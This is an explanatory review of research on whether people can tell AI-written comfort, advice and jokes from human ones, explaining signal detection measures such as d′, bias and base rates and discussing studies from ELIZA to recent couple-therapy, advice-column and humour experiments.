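# How well people detect emotion simulated by AI, and why it matters for trust

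## What does it mean to detect simulated emotion, and how is it measured?

Simulated emotion is any wording, voice or facial movement produced by an AI system that expresses a feeling. Examples include a chatbot's message of condolence and a synthetic voice that sounds angry or tender. The term applies whether or not the system feels anything. Psychologists and computer scientists test whether people can tell such expression from a human being's, a task called source detection, and how people respond once they know the source. The results matter for trust because people ordinarily treat sympathy as evidence that whoever offers it has noticed, cares and will probably act accordingly. That inference may fail when a machine can produce the same words.

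The problem is older than current AI. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the method was simple. The program scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply, so "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. When a user typed that a boyfriend had called them depressed, the program replied that it was sorry to hear it. The therapist's role made the program's lack of knowledge less noticeable. If a psychiatrist answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats.

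Weizenbaum described two different reactions to ELIZA. Some subjects were very hard to convince that it was not human. The better-known story came a year later, when Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, recalled a secretary who had watched the work for a long time and knew she was typing to a machine. After a few sentences, she still asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as testimony to the illusion of understanding. The evidence is thin, since it concerns one person, who may simply have wanted her employer not to read what she typed. The pattern became known as the ELIZA effect, which *To chat or bot to chat* (Coghlan, Leins and colleagues, 2023) defines as people's readiness to credit a computer with human qualities and purposes, sometimes while knowing that it has none.

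Studies of simulated emotion often conflate three questions: who produced a response, how good it is, and whether there is a feeling behind it. Source detection answers only the first. Ratings address the second, usually by measuring perceived empathy, meaning how understanding and caring a reader finds a response, whoever wrote it. No detection test settles the third. Mistaking a program for a person shows that its output resembles a person's, but neither that mistake nor a correct identification establishes whether the program feels anything.

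### Four designs

In the simplest experiment, researchers show a participant one item and ask whether a person or an AI made it. Most such studies are blind, meaning the researchers do not say who or what produced each item. But participants can tell from the question that some items came from a machine, so they are already suspicious, unlike someone opening a sympathy card.

In another design, judges see a human text and an AI text together and decide which is which. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used this design with 254 native speakers of Czech, and the AI texts came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A general tendency to answer "AI" cannot affect the result, since exactly one text in each pair is AI-generated, although a judge may still favour whichever text comes first. Comparison also makes the task easier. Under the standard statistical model set out below, an unbiased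 judge who gets 69% of single items right would get about 76% of pairs right with the same ability to tell them apart. Percentages from the two designs should not be compared without correcting for this difference. Outside the laboratory, people rarely receive a matching human message to compare.

In a live conversation, the judge can ask questions, as in the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, where an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. This format is the closest to how people meet a chatbot, but it is the hardest to control, because the outcome depends on what the judge asks, how long the exchange lasts and what instructions the AI system received. In 1966, Weizenbaum asked what experimental design would make such a test "more nearly rigorous and airtight". *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports one series of tests with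 GPT-4 and another with GPT-5. Interrogators could tell human from AI responses at better than chance, but how well they did so differed markedly between the two model generations, so a result of this kind applies only to the model tested.

The remaining design measures how readers' beliefs about the source affect their ratings. Researchers take messages written by people and by an AI system and label each "written by a person" or "written by an AI", regardless of who wrote it. Crossing true source with label gives four groups, which lets researchers separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the label. Suppose, with invented figures on a seven-point scale of empathy, that readers give AI messages 5.5 under a human label and 5.0 under an AI label, and give human messages 5.2 and 4.7. The AI wording then raises the rating by 0.3 points, and the AI label lowers it by 0.5, a drop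 known as the label penalty. A study that labelled every message truthfully would accurately find that readers rate the human messages higher, at 5.2 against 5.0, while a blind test of the same messages would accurately find the opposite.

Some researchers leave out the assigned labels and sort the ratings by what readers guessed. This method is weaker because the guesses are not randomly assigned. Readers may rate a message lower because they think it came from an AI, or they may dislike it first and then decide it came from an AI.

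### Hits, false alarms and d′

Before ELIZA appeared in print, Weizenbaum had suggested a way to measure the success of programs that seem intelligent. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the proposal, from a caustic 1962 article, to multiply the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. Measures like this leave out how often judges mistake people for machines. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's game, at least one judge ranked each of the two hidden humans as a machine. Without knowing how often such errors occur, we can't tell how well judges who correctly identify a machine can distinguish machines from people.

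Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, measures detection with two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI items that judges correctly call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human items that they wrongly call AI. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model behind these rates. Each item seems more or less machine-like to the judge. AI items and human items each produce a range of impressions, and the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" to every item above it. Lowering the threshold catches more AI items but also mislabels more human ones. Only a smaller overlap lets a judge raise the hit rate while reducing false alarms.

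Where the threshold sits is response bias, a leaning towards one answer regardless of the item. How far apart the two ranges lie is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of zero means judges cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. Many researchers measure bias with c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is negative when judges lean towards answering "AI" and positive when they lean towards "human".

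In an invented example, judges read 100 AI messages and 100 human ones, and label 70 of the AI messages and 60 of the human messages as AI. They are right about 70 AI messages and 40 human ones, or 55% of the total, though a headline could accurately report that people catch 70% of AI-written sympathy. Their d′ is 0.52 − 0.25, or about 0.27. They label most messages as AI, and do so only slightly more often when an AI wrote them. The table compares these judges with two other invented groups.

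| Judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 70% | 60% | 55% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Trusting | 30% | 21% | 54.5% | 0.28 | +0.67 |
| Sharper | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |

The trusting judges catch fewer than half as many AI messages as the suspicious judges but discriminate just as well. The sharper judges have twice the sensitivity of either group, but they would look worse than the suspicious judges if a report gave only the hit rate.

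Bias changes with circumstances, which is one reason to measure it separately. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries, which demand more evidence to convict when the sentence is severe. Something similar presumably holds for source detection. A wrong accusation has no consequences for a laboratory participant, but telling a friend that a chatbot wrote their condolences could seriously damage the friendship. People may therefore be much less willing to say "AI" in life than in an experiment, even if they are equally able to tell the difference.

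The distinction also matters for claims that people have improved. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) trained participants on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Anyone who answered "AI" to every image in that session would have been right 88% of the time, so the training could easily have made participants more suspicious without making them better at telling the images apart. Accuracy alone could not have ruled this out, but the researchers also checked sensitivity, which rose by 0.36, and the shift towards answering "AI", which was small and not statistically significant.

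The measure d′ is independent of bias only if both ranges of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and this can't be checked with a plain "human or AI" question. The assumption may well fail for emotional writing if one system's messages resemble one another more than messages from a hundred different people do. Also, d′ can't be calculated directly for a judge who catches every AI item, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which asked people to identify AI and human teammates, used a common correction that adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of items, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The study also let people answer "not sure" and did not count those answers as either "human" or "AI". Such small choices can change d′ noticeably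 when each judge sees only a few items.

### Base rates

Most experiments present roughly equal numbers of human and AI items, unlike people's inboxes. Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages, of which AI wrote 50 (5%) and people wrote 950. The suspicious judges in the table would flag 35 of the AI messages and 570 of the human ones as AI. Only 35 of the 605 flagged messages would be from AI, so a flag raises the probability of AI authorship from 5% to just under 6%. Someone who acted on these flags would wrong a human correspondent about sixteen times for every AI message they correctly identified.

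The sharper judges do only slightly better. When they answer "AI", they are right just under 10% of the time. To be right even half the time at this base rate, they would need a hit rate nineteen times their false alarm rate, for instance 95% against 5%.

As AI writing spreads, the same arithmetic makes an "AI" verdict more likely to be correct. If AI wrote 80% of the messages, the suspicious judges' "AI" verdict would be right 82% of the time, though nearly all of that accuracy would come from the base rate rather than their reading. Hit and false alarm rates do not depend on the mix, because researchers calculate each from only one kind of message, but the chance that a verdict is correct depends heavily on it. *Represented but misread* (2026), in which the judges were language models, calculates that an ideal judge told that 80% of the texts are from AI instead of 20% should multiply the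 odds that any given text is from AI by sixteen. A person who reads every message with the same suspicion, whatever the setting, ignores information that may be more useful than any feature of the prose.

### What an average conceals

Accuracy close to 50% can mean that people are guessing, or that they share a rule that works on half the material and fails on the other half. Suppose 90% of judges correctly identify five of ten messages, but only 10% correctly identify the other five. Their average accuracy is 50%, yet they agree with one another too strongly to be guessing. Averages from real experiments can hide a similar spread. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy of 56% for therapists' replies to couples and 51% for ChatGPT's, but accuracy on individual replies ranged from 33% to 78%. The distinction matters because people might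 be able to unlearn a shared mistaken rule, whereas nothing can be done about pure guessing.

Average accuracy hides differences between judges as well as between items. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six earlier experiments, with 4,600 participants, in which accuracy on AI-written self-descriptions was 50–52%. It also cites work in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) used 19 native speakers with advanced expertise to find the upper limit of human detection. That limit should not be used as an estimate of what the general public will notice, or vice versa.

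High warmth ratings for AI messages don't show that the messages pass for human, and if anything they suggest the opposite. If readers who don't know the source consistently rate AI messages as warmer than human ones, the two sets differ in a way readers can perceive. That difference could serve as a diagnostic cue, a feature that helps reveal the source. A judge who labeled the warmer message AI would do better than chance.

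Readers may fail to identify AI-written messages because they assume that the better message must be the human one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a poetry experiment that fits this explanation. Readers identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. But people do not always prefer AI content. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measured detection and reception separately for social media posts. Its participants were least accurate at recognising AI in text-only posts, yet across the study they received human-made posts more favourably than AI-generated ones, even when the human-made posts were false.

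## Can people tell AI-written comfort from a person's?

In most blind tests of written comfort and advice, people have done little better than chance at telling an AI system's replies from a professional's. The tests mostly used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked participants to judge replies to somebody else's problem. In many of them, the human writers did not know they would be compared with a machine, so they had no reason to try to sound human. Hatch and colleagues avoided this weakness in their couple-therapy experiment by telling the therapists that they were competing with an AI.

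### Thirteen therapists against GPT-4

The first author, who trained as a clinical psychologist, wrote 18 scenes from couple therapy that varied in subject, length and difficulty. Thirteen experts, nine of them with a background in couple therapy, each had a month to answer nine scenes. They worked in two groups. Each group ranked the other's answers by how likely they were to pass as human and to reflect good therapy, and only the top-ranked answer to each scene went forward.

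The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, comparable help. They wrote a prompt of several hundred words on empathy, professional ethics, cultural differences and the main schools of couple therapy, and told ChatGPT in it that its answers would compete with those of therapists. They then voted for the best of its answers to each scene.

In March 2024, 830 American adults read one answer to each scene, with chance deciding whether they saw the therapist's or ChatGPT's. They rated the answer on five statements, for instance that it was caring and understanding, and then guessed who had written it. Their accuracy of 56.1% on therapists' answers and 51.2% on ChatGPT's means a hit rate of 51.2% and a false alarm rate of 43.9%, which gives:

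d′ = z(0.512) − z(0.439) ≈ 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18

An unbiased judge with this sensitivity would be right about 54% of the time. With almost 15,000 judgments, that is reliably better than guessing, but nobody could depend on it in a particular case.

Accuracy varied between answers by more than sampling error alone would explain, since about 415 people judged each one, which puts the error at only about five percentage points in either direction. The table gives four of the scenes, with d′ calculated from the published percentages.

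| Scene | Therapist recognised | ChatGPT recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63.5% | 75.3% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 54.7% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 67.5% | 37.6% | 0.14 |
| 11 | 33.2% | 48.9% | −0.46 |
| All 18 | 56.1% | 51.2% | 0.18 |

In scene 6, readers could tell the two answers apart fairly well. In scene 12, they said "human" to most of what they read, including ChatGPT's answer, which made them seem good at spotting the therapist. The negative value for scene 11 means that readers noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, and two-thirds of them took the therapist for ChatGPT. The same reversal, usually milder, occurred in five of the 18 scenes. Each scene had only one answer from each source, so it is impossible to know whether the subject, the particular therapist or a stray phrase caused these results.

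Readers also liked ChatGPT's answers slightly more, rating them 27.7 on average, compared with 26.1 for the therapists' answers, on a scale from 5 to 35. Ratings differed much more depending on who readers believed had written the answer. ChatGPT's answers scored highest of all, at 29.97, when readers thought a therapist had written them, and 25.50 when readers recognised them as ChatGPT's. Therapists' answers scored 28.80 when readers recognised them and 22.74 when readers thought ChatGPT had written them.

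Readers may have marked an answer down because they suspected a machine wrote it, and Hatch and colleagues raise the possibility of "technophobia". But these were readers' own guesses, so they may equally have suspected a machine because they disliked the answer. Participants gave their rating before their guess, although they could have become suspicious while reading, particularly once the first scene had shown them what the questions would be. A third factor could also explain both judgments. A stilted sentence might lower the rating and raise suspicion, and someone who dislikes chatbots might mark harshly and be quick to suspect one. The researchers added this analysis after noticing the pattern in their data, and they advise caution in interpreting it.

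*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) assigned labels at random to relationship advice. An AI label lowered ratings of quality by 3–6% of the scale's range, which fell short of the study's threshold for significance. The gap between believers and doubters in the couple-therapy experiment was 15–20% of the range. The two studies used different texts and questions, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the larger gap arises because people who already dislike a text are more likely to suspect that AI wrote it.

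*Correction* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, August 2025) updated the paper's statements on funding and interests. Brigham Young University's psychology department paid for the study. The first author owns a business that offers therapy and conducts research, but the business did not fund the work and none of its clients appear in it. This gives little reason to doubt the detection result. A practising therapist has no obvious financial motive for wanting ChatGPT to do well, and the researcher who ran the preregistered analysis did not know which group was which.

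### Advice columns, and whether training helps

Lay readers had already failed a similar test in June 2023. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues put 50 readers' questions from ten well-known columns, including *Dear Abby* and *Miss Manners*, to GPT-4. They used its first reply each time, without asking it to be empathetic, and removed phrases that stated who or what was writing. Each of about 400 participants saw one question with the columnist's and GPT-4's replies and chose which was more empathetic, more helpful and so on. The researchers then revealed that one reply came from a computer and asked which. Participants got it right 54% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

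Corrected for the easier two-reply format, that 54% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.14, close to the couple-therapy figure. GPT-4's replies averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, but the difference hardly helped participants tell them apart. When the researchers asked for replies of matching length and recruited another 400 people, accuracy was 49%. Participants in both surveys clearly preferred GPT-4's replies when they didn't know the source, yet 77% in the first and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own questions.

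Professionals might do better, since they know what competent support sounds like. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Sweden with 43 clinicians (40 psychologists and three psychotherapists). The questions and expert answers came from a mental-health column in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, where psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists answer readers. The researchers gave a GPT-4 chatbot 20 published columns to draw on, told it to write in the style of a psychologist answering such a column, and had it answer six other questions. Clinicians read the expert's and the chatbot's answers to at least two of these six questions without knowing which was which.

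The clinicians correctly identified whether an answer came from an expert or AI 45% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. They rated the chatbot higher than the experts for emotional empathy, at 3.45 against 3.05 on a five-point scale, and for motivational empathy, the drive to respond helpfully to someone's needs. As in the couple-therapy experiment, they rated answers higher when they thought a person had written them. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for answers they attributed to AI.

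The study is too small to show that clinicians have no ability to tell the difference. The researchers had calculated that they needed more than 95 participants for questions with two possible answers, but they ran out of time and money. If each of the 104 pairs of answers counts as one independent judgment, the observed accuracy of 45% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 55%. That range rules out reliable detection on this material, but clinicians might still do slightly better than guessing. The texts were also unusually hard to judge. The team edited out signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, before showing the texts to anyone, and a single columnist wrote two-thirds of the expert answers. A clinician comparing a colleague's email with unedited chatbot output would have more clues.

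Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, came closer to that situation. They took 90 questions that people had posted to an online service where licensed therapists reply in public, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama with no further instructions. For each question, they randomly picked one of the three AI replies and one therapist's answer. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without any hint that AI was involved. Both groups later saw the answers again and estimated how likely it was that an AI had written each one, and neither was particularly good at it.

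Clinical training may not teach people to tell AI-written replies from a person's. A therapist learns to judge whether a reply would help a client, and GPT-4's replies did well by that standard. If clinicians expect the better reply to come from a colleague, their expertise could mislead them. The successful judges mentioned in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* had a different kind of experience, from using language models every day.

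### Conversation and suspicion

In conversation, judges can ask probing questions as well as read replies. Participants in *AI or human? Exploring the effects of user awareness in conversational dynamics with virtual avatars* (Kober, Streit and Wood, 2026) talked with either a human experimenter or an AI system. Ramos (2026) reports the results in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 detection studies. Participants who had heard beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned.

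The difference is large, but the review lists a sample of only 21 people, all women. If each person counts once in each figure, the true accuracy could be about 65–95% for the 85% figure and about 32–71% for the 52% figure. A warning may therefore help a lot or only a little, and a group this small cannot represent people in general.

If the effect is real, the warned participants probably reached 85% accuracy by noticing or doing something that the others didn't. They may have paid attention to timing and repetition, or asked questions they would otherwise have had no reason to ask. Just being more willing to say "AI" would hardly have moved overall accuracy from 52% if half of the conversations were with the AI system.

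Suspicion alone does little to help people who are reading fixed texts. Participants in the couple-therapy experiment had to choose between "ChatGPT" and "human therapist" 18 times, so they were suspicious by the second scene at the latest, but they still scored only 54%. The interrogators in *Beyond pass or fail* knew they were looking for a machine and could question it, and they beat chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5. A warning may therefore help mainly when the judge can act on it, though these studies are too different to compare with confidence.

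In daily life, people who receive a kind message are usually like the unwarned group, and few would test a sympathetic friend with trick questions. The 52% figure may therefore be the more relevant of the two for comfort that comes without a warning, though it comes from the same tiny sample.

*Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, published in February 2026, reports on 92 people who chatted live with a health chatbot called HeartBot for a median of about eleven minutes. Afterwards, 61 (66%) said they had been dealing with an artificial agent and 31 (34%) said a human. Those who rated the messages as more human-sounding were more likely to say "human". Without a false alarm rate, meaning how often people take a human for a chatbot, the 66% does not measure how well they could tell the two apart.

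Results for text in general are similar. Ramos collected 24 results on texts ranging from restaurant reviews to surgeons' manuscripts, and only two were clearly above chance. One was the warned group in the conversation study, and the other came from Hungarian readers of short narratives, who were right 66% of the time. This count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges and ignored how many texts each one read, so small studies could hardly ever qualify. For example, two raters identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result did not qualify because there were only two of them.

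### Would the results hold for real comfort?

In the couple-therapy experiment, a panel of researchers chose the best of several ChatGPT replies, which ordinary users don't have. This probably made ChatGPT's answers harder to detect, but choosing the therapists' most human-sounding answers should have had the opposite effect, so the net result is unclear. Howe and colleagues took GPT-4's first reply and Wang and colleagues picked replies at random, and judges in both studies still did poorly, so selection can't be the main reason for the results close to chance.

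The choice of human writers may matter more. All of these comparisons set AI systems against professionals, who write to strangers in careful, considerate and fairly impersonal prose, much as a chatbot does, but friends write differently. Festor and colleagues used texts from an earlier project in which ordinary people and GPT-4 advised a friend facing a breakup, and other readers scored each text from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human). Festor and colleagues kept the 50 most human-seeming texts from each source, all written under instructions to sound human. Even among these, the people's texts averaged 4.87 and GPT-4's 4.40. Readers thought both sets were probably human, but the gap was large compared with the variation within each set. This comparison covers only the most convincing texts, so it gives no accuracy rate for the whole collection. It does suggest that results from therapists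 and columnists may overstate how easily AI-written sympathy would pass for a friend's.

Judges don't seem to get better at recognizing AI-written comfort when they have more to read than a single reply to an invented scene. The Swedish experts' columns had a median length of 834 words, and clinicians still could not tell them from GPT-4's. In an earlier study that Hatch and colleagues describe, five relationship therapists assessed a whole session conducted by an AI system, and only two guessed that an AI had conducted it. Five people are too few to support a percentage, but evidently therapists can fail to recognize an AI even after a full session. These materials all lack a shared past. A friend can mention the hospital where they sat together last spring, but a therapist or chatbot replying to a vignette has no shared history to draw on.

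It is harder to say how people would judge replies to their own troubles. They know what they left out of their account, so they might notice when a reply fills the gaps with something generic. They also have more reason to care who is answering. But a distressed person may want the comfort to be real and may not look for signs that a machine wrote it.

Recent experiments have used participants' own experiences, but they don't settle whether people can tell AI-written comfort from a person's, because participants knew or chose the source. In the last study in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (January 2026), participants described something from their own lives for which they wanted empathy, then chose whether a human or an AI should respond. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also let people choose whom to share an emotional experience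 with. The 1,279 who picked the AI considered it much less judgmental than a person, while the 615 who picked a human saw no such difference. The ability to detect AI doesn't matter for people who deliberately choose it because they expect it not to judge them.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial with people receiving internet-based therapy for social anxiety. They expected to improve more with feedback from a human therapist, but those who received AI feedback improved almost as much. This is evidence about whether the support works, regardless of whether patients could have identified its source. An experiment on detection would have to give people an unlabelled reply to their own problem from a randomly chosen source, then ask who they thought had written it.

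The age of the models limits the findings most. GPT-4 produced the AI text in the couple-therapy experiment and in both advice-column studies, and later models write comfort differently. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored several models on how well they supported someone in simulated conversations. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, averaged 8.6, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between 11.3 and 11.6. The newer models did more to encourage the other person to talk and to express understanding, and they gave much less advice.

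A model that scores higher for empathy is not necessarily harder to detect. The newer models' scores also varied less from one conversation to the next, and the AI replies in that study resembled one another more than people's did. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that replies from six models followed a formula far more closely than human ones. Readers can't notice this from a single message, and most participants in the advice-column studies saw only a few, but someone who has received dozens might recognise the pattern at once.

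## Can people tell AI jokes from human ones?

An AI joke can be as funny as a human one and still be recognizable as AI-written. A reader may enjoy a pun and be sure that a machine wrote it, or mistakenly think that a person wrote a weak one. Commentators often overlook this difference. When raters scored memes captioned by GPT-4o above those captioned by people, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that "the meme Turing Test has been passed". Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* quoted the remark but noted that the researchers had not tested whether anyone could tell them apart.

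Nearly all the research on AI jokes concerns how funny they are. Few experiments have asked people to identify whether a person or an AI wrote a joke, and the two with usable figures tested models from 2019 and 2024.

### Guessing who wrote the joke

The older experiment is the more complete. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, showed 43 people 60 jokes from the discussion site Reddit and 20 generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Participants rated each joke and guessed whether a human or an AI had made it. They recognised the AI's jokes in 682 of 860 judgments, a hit rate of 79.3%, and wrongly called human jokes AI in 837 of 2,580, a false alarm rate of 32.4%:

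d′ = z(0.793) − z(0.324) ≈ 0.817 + 0.456 ≈ 1.27

That is about seven times the sensitivity of the readers in the couple-therapy experiment. Participants credited the funniest jokes to people and the weakest to the AI, so they seem to have judged largely by how funny they found each joke. This was a sensible rule because human jokes averaged 2.61 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-2's averaged 1.42. But it misled them about bad human jokes, and they attributed 49% of the human jokes they had rated below 3 to the AI.

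The same rule fails once a model writes jokes as good as the human ones, though people may still recognize its jokes by their style or repetition.

Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, tested a model that writes much better jokes, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study recruited 174 participants online and randomly assigned them to six groups. Each participant rated 25 jokes. The human jokes came from a printed collection of clean jokes, and Joshi screened both sets the same way. One group of about 30 people also guessed who had written each joke and rated their confidence. They were right 43% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.89 out of 5.

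Joshi describes this as close to chance, but that group saw only AI jokes, so the experiment measured a hit rate (43%) but no false alarm rate. If these people had labelled only 25% of human jokes as AI, their d′ would have been 0.50, a modest but real ability. Participants who expected a mixture may also have spread their answers across both options, which would pull the score towards 50% however perceptive they were. Two of the other groups rated a mixture of human and AI jokes, and asking them to guess the source of each joke would have supplied the false alarm rate. The experiment does show that people took more than half of Claude's jokes for human work and felt fairly sure of their guesses.

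Claude's jokes appeared to get higher ratings when Joshi hid their source. The group that didn't know who wrote them gave them 3.34 out of 5, while a group that was told gave them 2.93. But a third group also rated only Claude's jokes, and its scores were closer to the informed group's, although Joshi does not mention telling its members anything. Differences in taste between small groups could explain part of the gap. Bower and Steyvers tested each human joke under both a human and an AI label and found little difference, with average ratings of 2.83 and 2.77 respectively. *A funny companion* (2025) reports that brain responses to jokes also differ depending on whether the jokes are attributed to a human or an AI.

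Some of Joshi's participants thought they noticed a pattern, and one described the humour as "very structured, almost too perfect". Repetition could be an even stronger clue. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites a 2023 test by Jentzsch and Kersting in which over 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes repeated the same 25. The requests were nearly identical, so the figure overstates how often a model repeats itself when given a specific subject. As with formulaic AI-written comfort, only someone who sees many examples could notice the repetition.

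Most newer work doesn't test whether people can tell AI jokes from human ones. *Cross-Cultural Humor Perception in the Age of AI* (Krishna and Pfeiffer) describes a planned survey in which people will attribute jokes to a human, an AI or a collaboration, but it gives no results. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5, with one another and uses other language models as the main judges. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often people would recognise a current model's jokes.

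### As funny as whom?

AI systems were already writing funnier jokes than most amateurs in 2023. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, gave nine comic prompts to 105 American adults and to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. The prompts asked for things like a new meaning for the acronym "C.O.W.", a lesser-known room in the White House, and an honest verdict on a friend's terrible singing. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of the answers for funniness without knowing the source. Of these raters, 69.5% gave ChatGPT's answers a higher average rating, 26.5% preferred the human answers, and 4% rated them equally. ChatGPT outscored 63% of the human writers at filling in blanks and 87% at insults.

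The human writers were online workers who earned $2.58 for the whole task, so professional writers are a harder test. Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from the local-news section of *The Onion*, an American satirical paper, and asked for 20 more in the same style. Of the 217 students who rated a sample, 48.8% preferred *The Onion*, 36.9% preferred ChatGPT, and 14.3% had no preference. On a scale from 0 to 6, *The Onion* averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove they are equally funny, because the data are also compatible with *The Onion* leading by almost 0.3 points. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

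Literary Hub's *A USC study finds that some people think AI is as funny* objected that ChatGPT had merely copied a voice that human writers had spent years developing. The objection has some force because ChatGPT was given 50 example headlines, although Gorenz and Schwarz searched online and found no sign that it had copied its own headlines. The critic also conceded that some people perhaps "couldn't tell the difference", but nobody had asked the students whether a person or ChatGPT wrote each headline.

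One experiment used audience laughter, rather than on-screen ratings, to measure how funny jokes were. It tested Witscript, a program that writes jokes by combining a comedy writer's rules with one of OpenAI's GPT models. In 2024 the program's developer used it to produce jokes on eight news topics, and a writer for an American late-night talk show wrote jokes on the same topics. Each submitted their best joke for each topic. Stand-up comedian Mike Perkins performed the jokes in North Hollywood to audiences of 35 and 15, without knowing which ones came from Witscript. Each audience heard four jokes from each source, and on every topic the second audience heard the joke that the first had not.

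The researchers plotted the loudness of each laugh over time and took the area under the curve. Because typical loudness was the same for both audiences, this mostly measured how long people laughed. With the larger audience, the program's jokes averaged 106 units and the professional's averaged 104. With the smaller audience, the averages were 66 and 99. There were so few jokes, and they varied so much, that the test could have missed a large advantage for either side. The result does show that a program can produce some jokes that work in a comedy club, at least when an expert chooses them and a professional performs them. It doesn't show whether people can tell AI jokes from human ones, because Perkins told the audience that a friend had written some of the material.

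### Better on average, worse at best

*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025), the study behind Mollick's remark, compared captions for familiar internet images written by people working alone, by people who could consult GPT-4o, and by GPT-4o alone. Raters who did not know the source judged 150 memes of each kind. GPT-4o's memes had the highest average ratings for humour, creativity and shareability. But people working alone made the funniest individual memes, and people working with GPT-4o made the most creative and most shareable ones.

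These results are compatible because a set of jokes can have a lower average and still contain the best ones if its quality varies more. Suppose, with invented figures on a seven-point scale, that AI jokes average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while human jokes average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The AI is the safer choice for a single joke because its average is higher and it produces fewer very bad jokes. But if both sets follow a bell curve, about 3% of the human jokes will score above 4.5, compared with 0.5% of the AI's. The best of 150 jokes is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is roughly 5.1 for the people and 4.5 for the AI.

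Wu and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model produces solid memes with broad appeal while people produce the best ones. Their evidence about the best memes is weaker than their evidence about the averages. The 98 raters each judged 50 of the 450 memes, so each meme received only about eleven ratings, and the highest of 150 such scores will partly reflect luck in which raters judged that meme.

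A comparison of the best AI and human jokes also depends on who selects them. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that authors and audiences have already filtered out the weaker human jokes by the time one becomes famous, whereas researchers often take whatever a model produces. For a 2026 joke-writing contest with human judges, their own system generated 50 candidates per prompt using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then chose among them with a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of jokes. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, but it competed against other AI systems, so the ranking does not compare it with human comedians.

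When Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better, it agreed with people only 32–41% of the time, depending on the collection. A model they trained to choose agreed 64–83% of the time. But when they trained it on Reddit votes and tested it on the other two collections, agreement fell to 51–52%, barely better than chance, so one audience's taste in jokes did not reliably predict another's.

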